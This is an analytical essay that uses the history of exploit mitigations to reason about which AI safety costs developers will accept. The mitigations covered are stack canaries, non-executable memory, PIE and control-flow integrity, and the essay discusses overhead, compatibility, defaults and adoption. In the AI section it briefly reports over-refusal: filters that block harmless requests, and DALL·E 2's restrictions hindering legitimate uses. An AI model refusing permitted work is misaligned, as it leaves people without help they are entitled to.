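# What the adoption of exploit mitigations predicts about paying for safety in AI systems

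## What exploit mitigations are and how safety costs are counted

Exploit mitigations are changes to compilers, operating systems and processors that make software bugs harder to attack without removing them. (A compiler is the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor.) Almost all of these measures make programs run slower, use more memory or occasionally stop working. The people who build and run computers have accepted some of these drawbacks, left some of the measures unused, and switched others off to get their speed back.

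Companies that build and sell AI systems now face similar choices. A filter for dangerous requests uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless ones, and testing before release takes time that a competitor may not spend. Computer security has decades of such decisions on record, so it is a reasonable place to look for hints about which drawbacks AI companies will accept. Using that record requires some idea of what exploit mitigations defend against and a way of counting drawbacks that works in both fields.

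### Memory corruption

Suppose a program written in C sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name. A return address is stored shortly after those bytes, and the processor will continue from that address when the current function ends. C does not check that the name fits. If someone types 40 characters, the program copies all 40, and the extra characters overwrite the return address. If the user does this by accident, the program will probably just crash. An attacker can choose the extra characters to form the address of code they want to run, and the processor jumps to that code when the function ends.

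This is memory corruption, a program error that lets data be read or written outside the place meant for it. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues sort such errors into two families in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013). In one, a pointer (a stored memory address) runs past the end of its object, as with the long name. In the other, a pointer still refers to memory that the program has given back and that now holds something else. An attacker doesn't always need to overwrite a return address, since overwriting a variable that records whether the user is an administrator can be enough.

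A programmer who knows about the long name can fix the bug by checking the length before copying. That removes one error from one program, but Szekeres and colleagues considered it infeasible to find and fix all such errors. Another option is to use a language that prevents them by checking the bounds at every array access and managing memory automatically. In 2013, they called this the most obvious solution but an unrealistic one, because billions of lines of C and C++ were already in use and because operating systems and other fast programs need those languages' low-level features.

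Mitigation is the remaining option for code that nobody is going to rewrite and whose bugs nobody has found yet. A mitigation might stop the program when something has changed the memory next to the return address. The copying error is still there and a long name still crashes the program, but the program stops before the attacker can take control. The protection is also narrower than a fix, because a check on return addresses does not protect the administrator variable.

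### Overhead

Overhead is the extra time, memory or computing that a measure uses, as a percentage of the amount used without it. People usually measure it by timing a fixed job or by counting how many times an operation finishes in a fixed period (the throughput), as van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues explain in *SoK: Benchmarking Flaws in Systems Security* (2019). The same slowdown gives a different percentage with each method.

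If each task takes a fraction *o* longer, a fleet of servers needs (1 + *o*) times as many machines to do the same work. If throughput falls by a fraction *d*, it needs 1/(1 − *d*) times as many. For a company with 10,000 fully busy servers:

| Change | Calculation | Servers needed | Extra servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task takes 0.3% longer | 10,000 × 1.003 | 10,030 | 30 |
| Each task takes 10% longer | 10,000 × 1.10 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
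| Throughput falls by 50% | 10,000 ÷ 0.50 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

A 50% fall in throughput is a 100% overhead, because the same work takes twice as long. If *d* is the fall in throughput, the overhead is *o* = *d*/(1 − *d*). The two figures are almost equal at 1%, but the gap widens as the fall grows. *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, Heiser's list of ways in which researchers mismeasure performance, gives the example of a job that goes from 60 seconds to 80. The job takes 33% longer, but researchers who divide by the new time instead of the old one report 25%, which is the fall in throughput and makes the slowdown look smaller.

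Both formulas apply only to machines with no spare capacity, and real machines often have some. Heiser describes a modified network system whose throughput drops by 10% while the load on its processor climbs from 60% to 100%. Processor use per unit of data is load divided by throughput, so it rises from 0.60/1.00 to 1.00/0.90, an increase of 85%. An owner of 10,000 such servers who looked only at throughput would buy about 1,100 more. Restoring the old spare capacity as well would take about 8,500 more in total. A server that is busy 10% of the time can run a heavy security check with no visible loss of throughput, and its owner may not notice the extra load until they need the spare capacity for something else.

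A single percentage also doesn't show how overhead varies between programs. A check on function calls adds a lot of overhead to a program that makes many calls and almost none to one that spends its time in a single loop.

These mistakes are common. Van der Kouwe and colleagues checked 50 papers on security defences from leading conferences in 2010 and 2015 for 22 kinds of benchmarking flaw. The papers had five flaws on average, and only one had none. Some measured running time but not memory use, and some never tested for false alarms. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate cheating, but they mention pressure to stay under "fairly arbitrary" overhead thresholds. Ignoring idle processors almost always makes a measure's overhead look lower than it is. Overheads from research papers are therefore probably too low more often than too high, and figures from companies that ran a measure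 on their own machines deserve more weight.

### Compatibility, false positives and defaults

Besides slowing programs down, a mitigation can break compatibility, so that existing programs no longer work unchanged. Szekeres and colleagues separate source compatibility, where programmers need not edit their code, from binary compatibility, where a protected program still works with libraries that nobody has rebuilt. PointGuard, a proposal to encrypt every pointer in memory, had neither, and they give this as the primary reason it never spread. Binary compatibility leaves the old libraries open to attack, but it lets people adopt a mitigation piece by piece.

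A false positive occurs when a safety measure blocks or crashes a legitimate action. Poor compatibility can cause false positives. For example, a measure might record how far each pointer may reach. If an old library moves a pointer without updating that record, the next check halts a correct program. Szekeres and colleagues treat avoiding such faults as a very strict requirement, and call faults in normal operation unacceptable on production systems. No AI filter could meet that standard, because it has to infer what each request is for and will sometimes be wrong.

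The default is the setting a system has when nobody changes it. Opt-in measures are off by default, and opt-out measures are on. To use an opt-in measure, somebody has to hear about it, test it and take the blame if something breaks, which is a burden even when the overhead is close to zero. With an opt-out measure, that burden falls on whoever wants to turn it off.

Different people can fill four roles in a mitigation: building it, setting its default, paying for it, and being protected by it. Suppose engineers at one company write a new check for a compiler. The maintainers of a Linux distribution decide whether to turn it on in the software they ship. If they do, a firm that runs its website on that distribution pays for the processor time the check uses. Much of the benefit goes to the firm's customers, whose records a thief would otherwise have taken and who had no part in these decisions.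 Measures would probably do better where a single organisation holds several of these roles, because it can weigh its own costs against its own benefits.

### Safety costs in AI

In AI, the same roles belong to the developer, which builds the model; the deployer, which puts it to use and can often change its settings; the users; and third parties, who neither build nor use the system but can be harmed by it. There are more kinds of safety costs in AI than in the security cases.

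Computing is the most familiar cost. A developer may run a classifier, often a small model, that sorts requests or answers into allowed and blocked, and the server arithmetic above applies to it directly. If the check must finish before the user sees anything, answers also arrive later, and buying more servers may not reduce that delay.

In AI, wrongly refused requests are false positives. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Its author, Leike, co-led OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and found more users. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

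Training a model to behave well can also make it less capable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human ratings of its answers, scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the drop, and the human raters liked the answers just as much.

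The remaining kinds are human attention and delay. If a person must approve each important step of an agent (an AI model that takes actions such as running commands), the work can go no faster than that person reads. As for delay, Leike estimates that OpenAI needed about nine months to get from the raw GPT-3 to an aligned model, and three months for a later model, once the team could reuse its code and data.

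Leike proposes measuring lost capability in a common unit, the extra computing a developer must use on each request to restore the lost performance. If the safer model has to produce two answers to every request and keep the better one, the overhead is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of all tasks and one on the rest, the overhead is 30%, because the average is 1.3 answers per task (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4). Leike incorrectly gives 40% for this case. Our fleet of 10,000 would grow to 20,000 in the first case and 13,000 in the second. This unit is equivalent to the overhead measured in security, so some AI safety measures can be compared directly with security ones. It doesn't cover every loss, because extra computing can't recover a request that the developer's policy wrongly forbids or a month of delay.

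### The "alignment tax"

AI researchers often call these costs the alignment tax, though the idea is older than the term. In February 2017, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. He based the argument mostly on other kinds of engineering. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, and that NASA has produced nearly bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line.

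The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page, Christiano thought the tax could be dealt with by persuading or coordinating people to pay it, or by doing research to reduce it. A summary under Christiano's post *ai alignment landscape* says the tax in that talk covered getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not making it competent. "Safety cost" is the better term for the cost of filters and permission prompts, because they protect people whatever the model is trying to do.

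The term soon moved from talks to experiments. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models of different sizes a 4,600-word prompt of invented, well-behaved conversations. Small models did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt, perhaps because it confused them. Large models did about equally well either way. Researchers still use the term for lost ability. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), for example, applies it to a model that got worse at multi-turn conversations after training on human preferences.

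Leike's post divides the alignment tax into three kinds: performance taxes are losses in what the model can do, development taxes are the effort and money spent aligning it, and time-to-deployment taxes are the resulting delay in release. (AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date.) The distinction matters for adoption because a performance tax applies to every request, while a development tax applies once per model. Leike roughly guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and that most of it didn't depend on the model's size.

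A safety cost can also be negative. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training made the model better for those users, so a developer could want it without caring about safety. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog post about this and similar results, objects that such training may have a low safety cost because it provides hardly any safety, and none that would last as models grow more capable. The post also compares AI with cars. Early manufacturers had to make cars less dangerous before they were much use to anyone, but later safety features made the ride worse, and some never came into use. If AI follows the same pattern, the early measures with low safety costs are a poor guide to what developers will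 do about measures with high ones.

Leike suspected that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for companies selling access to models, because their customers can switch so easily. Szekeres and colleagues had put the limit for security measures at roughly the same figure. But Leike also describes a case where a much larger percentage would be bearable. If the computing for safety research is 1% of what a new model costs to develop, a 1,000% tax on that research raises it to only 11%, and no customer is comparing prices. A percentage may therefore mean little until one knows what it is a percentage of and who bears it.

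## Stack canaries, non-executable memory and address randomization

Desktop computers, servers and phones now use three exploit mitigations as standard, and each blocks a different step of the attack on the 16-byte name. Stack canaries detect when an attacker overwrites the return address, address randomization hides which address to put there, and non-executable memory stops the processor from running code that the attacker has supplied. In their usual form, all three slow programs very little. But full address randomization slowed programs considerably on 32-bit processors, and most Linux programs went without it for more than a decade.

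### How each measure works

The stack is the area of memory where a program keeps the local variables and return address of each running function. When canaries are on, the compiler adds a few instructions at the start of a function to place a secret random number between the local variables and the return address, and a few more at the end to check that the number hasn't changed. A 40-character name overwrites the number before it reaches the return address, so the check fails and the program stops with an error message.

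*Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) explains that on 64-bit Linux the secret number always includes a zero byte. C's text-copying functions stop at a zero byte, so an attacker who has learned the number can't use one of them to write it back and carry on to the return address. Canaries don't protect against a bug that lets the attacker choose which position in an array to write to, because the attacker can skip over the number and write to the return address directly.

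Compilers keep the overhead down by leaving some functions unprotected. GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, has one option that covers only functions with text buffers of at least 8 bytes, a "strong" option that covers any function with a local array (and some others), and a third that covers every function. Depuydt and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.09% and 0.42% for the strong option on two sets of standard benchmarks, and 2.18% and 3.21% for covering every function. Covering every function caught hardly any more overflows in their tests than the strong option did, so the strong option gives nearly all of the protection for less than a seventh of the overhead.

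With non-executable memory, the operating system marks small blocks of memory, called pages, and the processor refuses to run code from them. In the classic attack, the long name contains the attacker's instructions, and the new return address points back into the name. If the stack is non-executable, the program crashes instead of running those instructions. Szekeres and colleagues put the overhead at zero because the hardware does the checking. Non-executable memory does cause trouble for programs that write code while they run, as web browsers do to speed up JavaScript.

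Attackers responded by reusing code already in memory. They can point the return address at an existing library function, or chain together short sequences of existing instructions that each end in a return. The processor can't distinguish this from the program's normal use of the same code.

To reuse code, an attacker has to know where it is. Address randomization makes this harder by putting the stack, the libraries and other regions of memory in different places each time a program starts. How much it helps depends on the number of possible places. *Too much PIE is bad for performance* (Payer, 2012) reports 16 random bits on 32-bit Linux, which makes 65,536 positions. An attacker who can try again after each crash, as on a server that restarts automatically, can feasibly guess the right one. This takes about 33,000 guesses on average if the layout stays the same, and about 65,000 if it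 changes every time. A 64-bit address leaves room for far more positions.

Attackers can also use one bug to read an address from the running program, then exploit the program in a second step. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that beat both non-executable memory and randomization in this way. Five ran a script inside the victim's program, such as JavaScript in a browser, to work out the addresses during the attack.

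### When they arrived

| Measure | Early versions | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | StackGuard, 1998; ProPolice, 2000 | in GCC from 2005 | in Microsoft's C++ compiler from 2002, on by default from the 2005 version |
| Non-executable memory | Exec Shield, 2004 | GCC support from 2003 | Windows XP Service Pack 2, 2004 |
| Address randomization | PaX, 2001 | in the kernel from 2005 | Windows Vista, 2007 |

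Microsoft was cautious with non-executable memory. By default, Windows XP Service Pack 2 protected only Windows's own programs and services, a setting called OptIn, and an administrator had to change the setting to cover everything else. The overhead was negligible, but older programs that ran code from data memory would have crashed, and customers would have blamed the update. Windows Server 2003 got the opposite default, OptOut, a year later. Vista's address randomization was also limited at first to programs whose developers had set an option when building them.

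On Linux, the defaults are mostly up to the maintainers of distributions, which package the kernel with thousands of other programs. Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags* describes a version of the compiler GCC altered to turn canaries on, with exemptions for a few programs that don't work with them. Gentoo, whose users compile most programs themselves, made canaries the default with GCC 4.8.3, according to *GCC 6 defaults to USE="pie ssp"* (Maier, 2017). Tests in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that the compiler in Debian 10, released in July 2019, applied all three measures by default.

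### Programs at a fixed address

Until the mid-2010s, Linux loaded most main programs at the same address every time, even though it randomized the addresses of libraries. This gave attackers code at a known location. Szekeres and colleagues write that attackers can always bypass randomization if any code or data stays at a fixed address.

A program can be loaded at different addresses only if it is a position-independent executable (PIE). Ordinary programs contain fixed addresses for their own data and functions, whereas a PIE calculates them from where it was loaded. Libraries were already position-independent, because many programs share them and each may load them at a different address, so randomizing them added no overhead. Making the main program position-independent did add some overhead.

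The reason is a shortage of registers, the storage slots inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. A 32-bit x86 processor has eight, and a program can use six or seven of them for its own values. GCC's position-independent code used one of these to hold the program's location in memory, so the program had to move other values to memory and back more often.

Payer timed 19 benchmark programs on such a system and found that PIE slowed them by 10% on average. Four slowed by less than 2% and seven by more than 10%. A chess program and the Perl interpreter slowed the most, by about 26%. Ubuntu's developers built only 27 programs as PIE in version 11.10, citing a slowdown of 5–10%.

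64-bit x86 processors removed most of the problem. They have 16 registers and can address memory relative to the instruction being executed, so a PIE no longer needs to reserve a register. In a quick test with smaller inputs, Payer measured an average overhead of 3.61% on the same machine in 64-bit mode.

Compiler developers also reduced the penalty on the older processors. They stopped reserving the register during GCC 5's development, according to the bug report *Inefficient address pre-computation in PIC mode* (enkovich.gnu, 2015). *Performance regression in pic mode after r220674* (Rumyantsev, 2015) found that a follow-up patch sped up almost all 32-bit position-independent benchmarks, though one got much slower.

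### Why the distributions changed their minds

Contributors to Fedora, a distribution sponsored by Red Hat, argued about PIE in public. For years Fedora required hardening only for what Red Hat's *Position Independent Executables (PIE)* calls a "conservative list" of packages, and left the rest to individual packagers. In 2013, in *Using PIE by default on AMD64*, a contributor called halfie proposed hardening every 64-bit package. OpenBSD, another free operating system, had just made PIE the default on 64-bit x86 and six other processor types, though not on 32-bit x86.

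Besides Payer's 3.61%, the proposal included measurements by halfie, who reported slowdowns of 2–3.5% for two chess programs and a compression tool, and no measurable slowdown for Firefox, several databases or audio encoding. LibreOffice would take up to a quarter of a second longer to start, because PIE doesn't work with a tool Fedora used to speed up loading. Contributors to the oss-sec mailing list later suggested that ordinary programs might slow down so little because many of them do their heavy computation in libraries, which were already position-independent.

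Jakub Jelinek, a Red Hat compiler developer who had helped design PIE, objected strongly. Jelinek's small test program, which did almost nothing but call functions and update variables, ran 21% slower as a PIE. Jelinek called the 3.61% "a significant slowdown and several years of compiler improvements", and thought that people greatly exaggerated the security benefit on 64-bit systems. One argument was that 64-bit programs pass function inputs in registers, which an overflow on the stack doesn't reach. Another contributor replied much later that attackers have routine ways to fill registers using chains of existing code. Fedora's engineering committee rejected the proposal five to two.

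The proposal came back in January 2015. By then Jelinek had timed a real job, building GCC, and reported in *F22 System Wide Change* that a position-independent compiler took 2.1% more processor time. The committee refused the change for Fedora 22, mainly because packagers would have had too little time to fix whatever broke in a full rebuild. A few weeks later it approved the same change for Fedora 23 with five votes in favour (jreznik, 2015, *F23 System Wide Change*).

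The overhead had changed little since 2013, and Jelinek still objected. But the loading tool was no longer on by default, some committee members were new, and phones had started to require PIE. The committee was comparing a small, known slowdown with a security benefit that nobody had quantified.

Most other large distributions followed within two years:

| Distribution | PIE by default on 64-bit x86 | PIE by default on 32-bit x86 |
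|---|---|---|
| Fedora | version 23, 2015 | version 23, 2015 |
| Ubuntu | 16.10, October 2016 | 17.10, October 2017 |
| Debian | version 9, 2017 | version 9, 2017 |
| Gentoo | with GCC 6.3, May 2017 | |
| Arch Linux | by July 2017 | |

Arch Linux's *Compile with --enable-default-pie* (2016) notes that GCC 6 made the switch easier by adding a build option that turns PIE on by default for everything the compiler produces. Arch's developers asked volunteers to run a test suite before deciding. In *Changing compilation flags*, McRae (2016) announced that a group of hardening options had slowed programs by less than 1% at worst, and that Arch would therefore adopt them. In Debian's *Enabling PIE by default for Stretch* (2016), the proposer cited a "vastly reduced" performance penalty on x86 and gave objectors a week to respond, and nobody raised a major concern.

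Ubuntu's decision about 32-bit processors is harder to explain by overhead. In *disable -pie when gcc has it enabled by default*, Beattie (May 2016) wrote that Ubuntu had no plans to use PIE on them. Ubuntu turned it on the following year, saying the security benefits were significant enough, and its documentation still gives the slowdown as 5–10%. By then few people were running demanding work on 32-bit machines, which probably made the slowdown easier to accept.

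### The 10% rule

When Szekeres and colleagues surveyed the field in 2013, PIE on 32-bit processors was one of many defences that had not caught on. They judged each defence by the attacks it stopped, its overhead in time and memory, and its compatibility, including whether programmers could still compile each library separately. This is a selection from their comparison:

| Defence | Average overhead | Maximum overhead | In wide use in 2013 | Compatibility problems |
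|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | yes | programs that write code as they run |
| Randomized libraries | 0% | 0% | yes | needs movable code |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | yes | none |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of return addresses) | 5% | 12% | no | error handling |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% | 25% | no | old libraries, separate compilation |
| PIE on 32-bit x86 | 10% | 26% | no | needs movable code |
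| Baggy Bounds | 60% | 127% | no | none |
| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | no | old libraries |

"SoK: Eternal War in Memory" concluded that defences with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption. Some people in industry wanted less than 5%, a limit that also appeared in the rules of the BlueHat Prize, Microsoft's contest for new defences. The overhead figures are rough estimates because they come from each tool's developers, who used different machines and programs.

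The defences at the bottom of the table offered much more protection than canaries do. SoftBound records which memory each pointer may access and checks that record every time the program reads or writes through the pointer. This check would have stopped the long name before it reached the canary. If every part of a program has this protection, no pointer can be used to access memory past the end of its object, which SoftBound's developers proved formally.

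Baggy Bounds makes the checks cheaper by wasting some memory. It rounds the size of every object up to a power of two and starts the object at a multiple of that size. A 40-byte object gets 64 bytes, for example, and its address is a multiple of 64. The program then needs to store only one small number, 6, because 2⁶ is 64. Clearing the last six bits of any address inside the object gives its start, and adding 64 gives its end. This still slowed programs by 60%. Since the survey lists no compatibility problems for Baggy Bounds, it is the clearest example of a defence that failed on speed. (Later bounds checks in C++ have much lower overheads.)

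PointGuard, which encrypts pointers, failed because of compatibility. Libraries that had not been rebuilt would have treated the encrypted pointers as real addresses. Write Integrity Testing, which restricts each write to the objects that the program's source code allows, also had trouble with old libraries. Szekeres and colleagues considered its overhead low and blamed its failure on compatibility. They said the same of an early measure that guards jumps.

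### Is the rule a cause or a pattern?

The survey can't show how much overhead is acceptable. Every widely used defence in it has an average overhead of about zero, and the lowest overhead among the unused ones is 5%. A limit of 1% would fit those data as well as a limit of 5%. Most of the slower defences also had compatibility problems, so it is often unclear which drawback prevented adoption.

Fedora's votes are better evidence, because the overhead stayed nearly the same while the decision changed. The committee rejected PIE on 64-bit processors in 2013 and accepted it two years later, though its overhead was under the 5% limit both times. Ubuntu then accepted PIE on 32-bit processors, where its own documentation puts the overhead at 5–10%. Low overhead made adoption possible in these cases but did not determine the decision.

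The rule may also have become partly self-fulfilling. Wang and Liu (2019), in *GPT Conjecture* (the letters stand for granularity, performance and timeliness), cite the 5% and 10% figures and then define "acceptable performance" as a running-time overhead below 10%. If researchers drop or trim designs that miss this target, companies will rarely have the chance to accept a slower one, and the limit will seem to come from the companies.

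People also disagree about which overhead to compare with the limit. Supporters of PIE in Fedora quoted averages and tests of popular programs, while Jelinek replied with the 21% from a program built to show the problem. The same disagreement arose over a proposal to make the Linux kernel itself position-independent, in a discussion archived by Openwall (2017). The proposal listed an overhead of up to 10% for work that keeps the kernel busy and 0.5% for a more typical job. A critic wrote that the 10% overhead "wipes out about 5-10 years worth of painstaking optimizations". A month later, after tests with a newer GCC, participants could no longer distinguish the overhead from random variation.

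The worst case probably matters less when the programs that suffer it can be exempted. A distribution can switch PIE off for a chess program and leave it on for everything else, so its users as a whole experience something close to the average. halfie suggested this in 2013, proposing a list of exempt packages to replace the list of hardened ones. A kernel, by contrast, is a single program that serves every kind of work on the machine, so a company whose work is the worst case can't exempt itself without giving up the protection altogether.

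Exemptions also let Fedora adopt hardening despite a much larger slowdown. Its 2015 change included a linker flag that makes programs look up all their library functions at startup, so that the table of addresses can then be locked. One developer found that a package's build time rose 40%, from two and a half minutes to three and a half. The flag also broke some graphics drivers and, later, modules of a command shell. The packager of GnuTLS, an encryption library, dealt with a similar fault by turning the flag off for that package. In *Harden All Packages*, Kurik's (2015) description of the change, the main difference was that packagers now had to add a line to avoid hardening, whereas before they had to add one to get it.

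### Embedded devices

Low overhead and ready-made tools have not been enough to bring these measures to routers, cameras and network storage boxes, though many of these devices run Linux on processors that support all three. Yu and colleagues downloaded 18,020 firmware images (the software a manufacturer installs on a device) from 38 vendors, managed to unpack 10,685 of them, and examined about 3 million programs and libraries. They ran the same checks on 34,000 files from Debian.

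| Measure | Embedded devices | Debian |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 29.7% | 85.3% |
| Non-executable stack | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Position-independent programs | 11.6% | 94.0% |

The overall figure for canaries overstates their use across the industry, because two makers of storage devices, QNAP and Synology, supplied more than half of the files and used canaries fairly often. Without those two vendors, the rate falls to 3.28%. Eleven vendors used no canaries, while AVM, a German router maker, had them in 81.5% of its files.

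Kernels were less well protected. The most common kernel measure, a version of stack canaries, was present in 159 of 2,831 kernels, or 5.6%. Of these kernels, 2,078 were too old to offer it. About a fifth of the other 753 had it. Old software therefore explains most of the gap, but vendors with a new enough kernel still usually left the option off.

Yu and colleagues inferred the vendors' reasons from the firmware and did not ask the vendors directly. One likely cause is old build tools. Many vendors build their systems with Buildroot, a tool that automatically compiles a small Linux system. Buildroot did not fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after GCC did. Vendors also used versions of Buildroot that were five years old on average. Most of the 690 images the researchers traced to Buildroot came from versions released in 2012 or earlier, which supported none of the measures.

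Vendors also reuse compiled programs instead of rebuilding them. Only 8.9% of the files were unique, so the average file turned up about 11 times, and more than 11,000 files appeared in the products of several vendors. A company that receives a compiled program can't add canaries to it without the source code. Vendors also built kernels more than five years after their release, on average, perhaps because keeping a kernel that already works on a device is safer than switching to one that might break something.

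Overhead may also have played a part. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, canaries slowed the benchmarks by 6.6%, and five measures together slowed them by 10.9% and made the files 17.3% larger. Those figures are much higher than those from desktop processors, and they fall around the supposed limit. But overhead can't explain the missing non-executable stacks, which added no overhead on the same machine.

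Most of those were on devices with MIPS processors, a type common in routers. Linux used to handle certain arithmetic instructions on MIPS by placing code on the stack and running it there, so the stack had to stay executable. A kernel patch ended this in 2016. The share of programs with a non-executable stack rose from almost none before 2010 to nearly all in the newest images, from 2020 and 2021. Yu and colleagues credit much of the rise to newer kernels, which gave vendors the protection as part of an upgrade.

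Canaries and PIE, which vendors had to turn on when they compiled their programs, showed no such improvement. Among 699 products with several firmware versions, the share of files with canaries rose in 83 and fell in 121. Devices exposed to the internet did no better than others, and neither did programs with a known memory corruption bug. A vendor would have had to update its tools, recompile its programs and test them again, and someone buying a router can't easily tell whether the vendor did so.

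## Control-flow integrity and Windows memory integrity

The router makers that shipped programs without canaries could have added them by recompiling with newer tools. Control-flow integrity (CFI), a later defence against attacks that reuse existing code, can take much more work to add because its checks sometimes stop working programs. Its average overhead in the main compilers is under 5%. Google and Microsoft have built it into their operating systems, but Linux distributions hardly use it.

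### Checking where a program jumps

Most jumps in a program go to a fixed place written into the code, which attackers can't normally change. An indirect jump instead reads its destination from ordinary memory while the program runs. A text editor, for example, might store the address of the function to run when someone presses a certain key. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the next press of that key start any code already in memory.

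With control-flow integrity (CFI), the compiler works out which addresses each indirect jump may reach and records them in the program. It also inserts a check before the jump that stops the program if the jump's target isn't one of those addresses.

Compilers can't work out exactly where every jump should be allowed to go, so they permit some destinations that the program would never use. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that should call one function at one point and a second function at another. If both functions take an integer, a compiler that checks only the function's type will permit either function at both points.

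Some versions of CFI are much looser than others. Microsoft introduced its version, Control Flow Guard, with Visual Studio 2015 Preview in November 2014. It lets an indirect call go to the start of almost any function. Clang, the compiler Google uses for Chrome and Android, has a stricter version that allows an indirect call only if the function's inputs and result have the types the caller expects.

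A looser list of allowed destinations leaves attackers more code to use. Burow and colleagues calculate that ruling out 99.9% of the destinations in a common 1.8 MB library would still leave 1,841, which is probably enough for an attack. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clang's stricter checks blocked exploits for two of the four known bugs tested.

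### Shadow stacks

A return from a function is also an indirect jump, since the return address is in memory. A compiler could list every place that calls the function and allow returns only to those places, but attackers can still choose among the many callers of a widely used function. *Shining Light on Shadow Stacks* (Burow, Zhang and Payer, 2019) calls such lists too imprecise and recommends a shadow stack instead.

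A shadow stack is a second copy of the return addresses, kept in memory that the attacker can't reach. Each function call stores its return address in both places, and each return compares the two. If a long name overwrites the address on the ordinary stack, the copies differ and the program stops. The comparison also catches an attacker who writes to the return address directly without changing the canary.

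The comparison can fail in a correct program when an error occurs. Suppose function A calls B, B calls C, and an error in C sends the program straight back to A. The ordinary stack drops two return addresses at once, and the shadow stack has to drop the same two or the next comparison will fail. A program with several threads also needs a separate shadow stack for each one.

### A correct program that the check stops

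The type check in Clang causes more trouble. Suppose a server keeps a list of functions to run when it shuts down, each declared to take a pointer to any kind of data. A programmer adds close_log, which takes a pointer to a log file, and tells the compiler to treat it like the others. Both kinds of pointer are addresses, and on common processors functions receive them the same way, so close_log works. The C standard doesn't allow this call, but compilers usually accept it.

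With Control Flow Guard on, the server still shuts down normally, because close_log is the start of a function. Clang's check crashes the server because the types differ. The crash is a false positive, since nobody was attacking. A programmer could fix it in a minute by declaring that close_log takes the general kind of pointer and converting it inside the function. Finding the fault may take much longer, because the server runs normally until someone shuts it down.

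This pattern can appear almost everywhere in real programs. The security firm Trail of Bits tried to protect strongSwan, a program for private network connections, and describes the result in *The Challenges of Deploying Security Mitigations* (2017). strongSwan's core library sends most of its indirect calls through an interface whose types don't match. Clang lets developers exempt code from the checks with an ignore list, but here the list would have had to cover nearly every indirect call, leaving almost nothing protected.

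Trail of Bits planned to compare the speed of Control Flow Guard and Clang's checks on osquery, a program for inspecting the state of a computer. The company's engineers turned on Control Flow Guard for the Windows version in about 15 minutes by changing two lines of a build script. After weeks of work and two bug reports to Clang's developers, they still had no working Linux version with Clang's checks, so they never made the comparison.

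osquery includes many other libraries in its own program file, and each of those includes more. Clang's CFI generally needs every one of them to have the checks. If a developer misses one, the build tools give no warning and the finished program crashes. Control Flow Guard works with a mixture of protected and unprotected code. The engineers could therefore protect osquery's own code and leave the libraries for later, at the price of some unguarded jumps.

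### How much CFI slows programs

Burow and colleagues ran several versions of CFI on the same machine and compared each with unprotected programs from the same compiler:

| Version | What it checks | Average overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Control Flow Guard | indirect calls in general | 2.3% |
| Clang 3.7 | method calls in C++ that depend on an object's type | 1.1% |
| Clang 3.9 | those calls and calls through function pointers | 4.4% |
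| GCC | method calls in C++ that depend on an object's type | 4.6% |

The developers of the original 2005 design reported an average slowdown of 16% on older benchmarks. The newer averages are all below the 5% limit that some people in industry wanted, and Burow and colleagues conclude that speed is no longer a good reason to reject CFI. Programs that make many indirect calls slow down more. Clang 3.9's checks slowed a program that processes XML documents by 7.2% and one that draws 3D scenes by 8.9%.

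The same experiment found compatibility problems in five of the 19 C and C++ benchmark programs, even though many researchers had used these programs for years. Clang 3.9's checks halted three until the experimenters patched them, and the other two, including a version of the compiler GCC, would not build and run with the checks at all.

### Android, Linux and the browsers

Trend Micro's *An In-depth Look at Control Flow Guard Technology in Windows 10* reports that Microsoft enabled support for Control Flow Guard in Windows 10 and an update to Windows 8.1. Developers still have to turn it on for each program, because Microsoft's compiler leaves the option off by default. Windows's own libraries come with the protection, so developers who turn it on get protected system code without further work.

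Google began using Clang's checks in Android in 2018, for the kernel and parts of the rest of the system, and added shadow stacks a year later. Houy and Bartel (2024), in *Twenty years later*, wrote a tool that looks for the checks in compiled programs and libraries, and ran it on Android and two Linux distributions:

| System | Checks on indirect calls | Shadow stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Android 13 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
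| Ubuntu and Debian | under 1% | |

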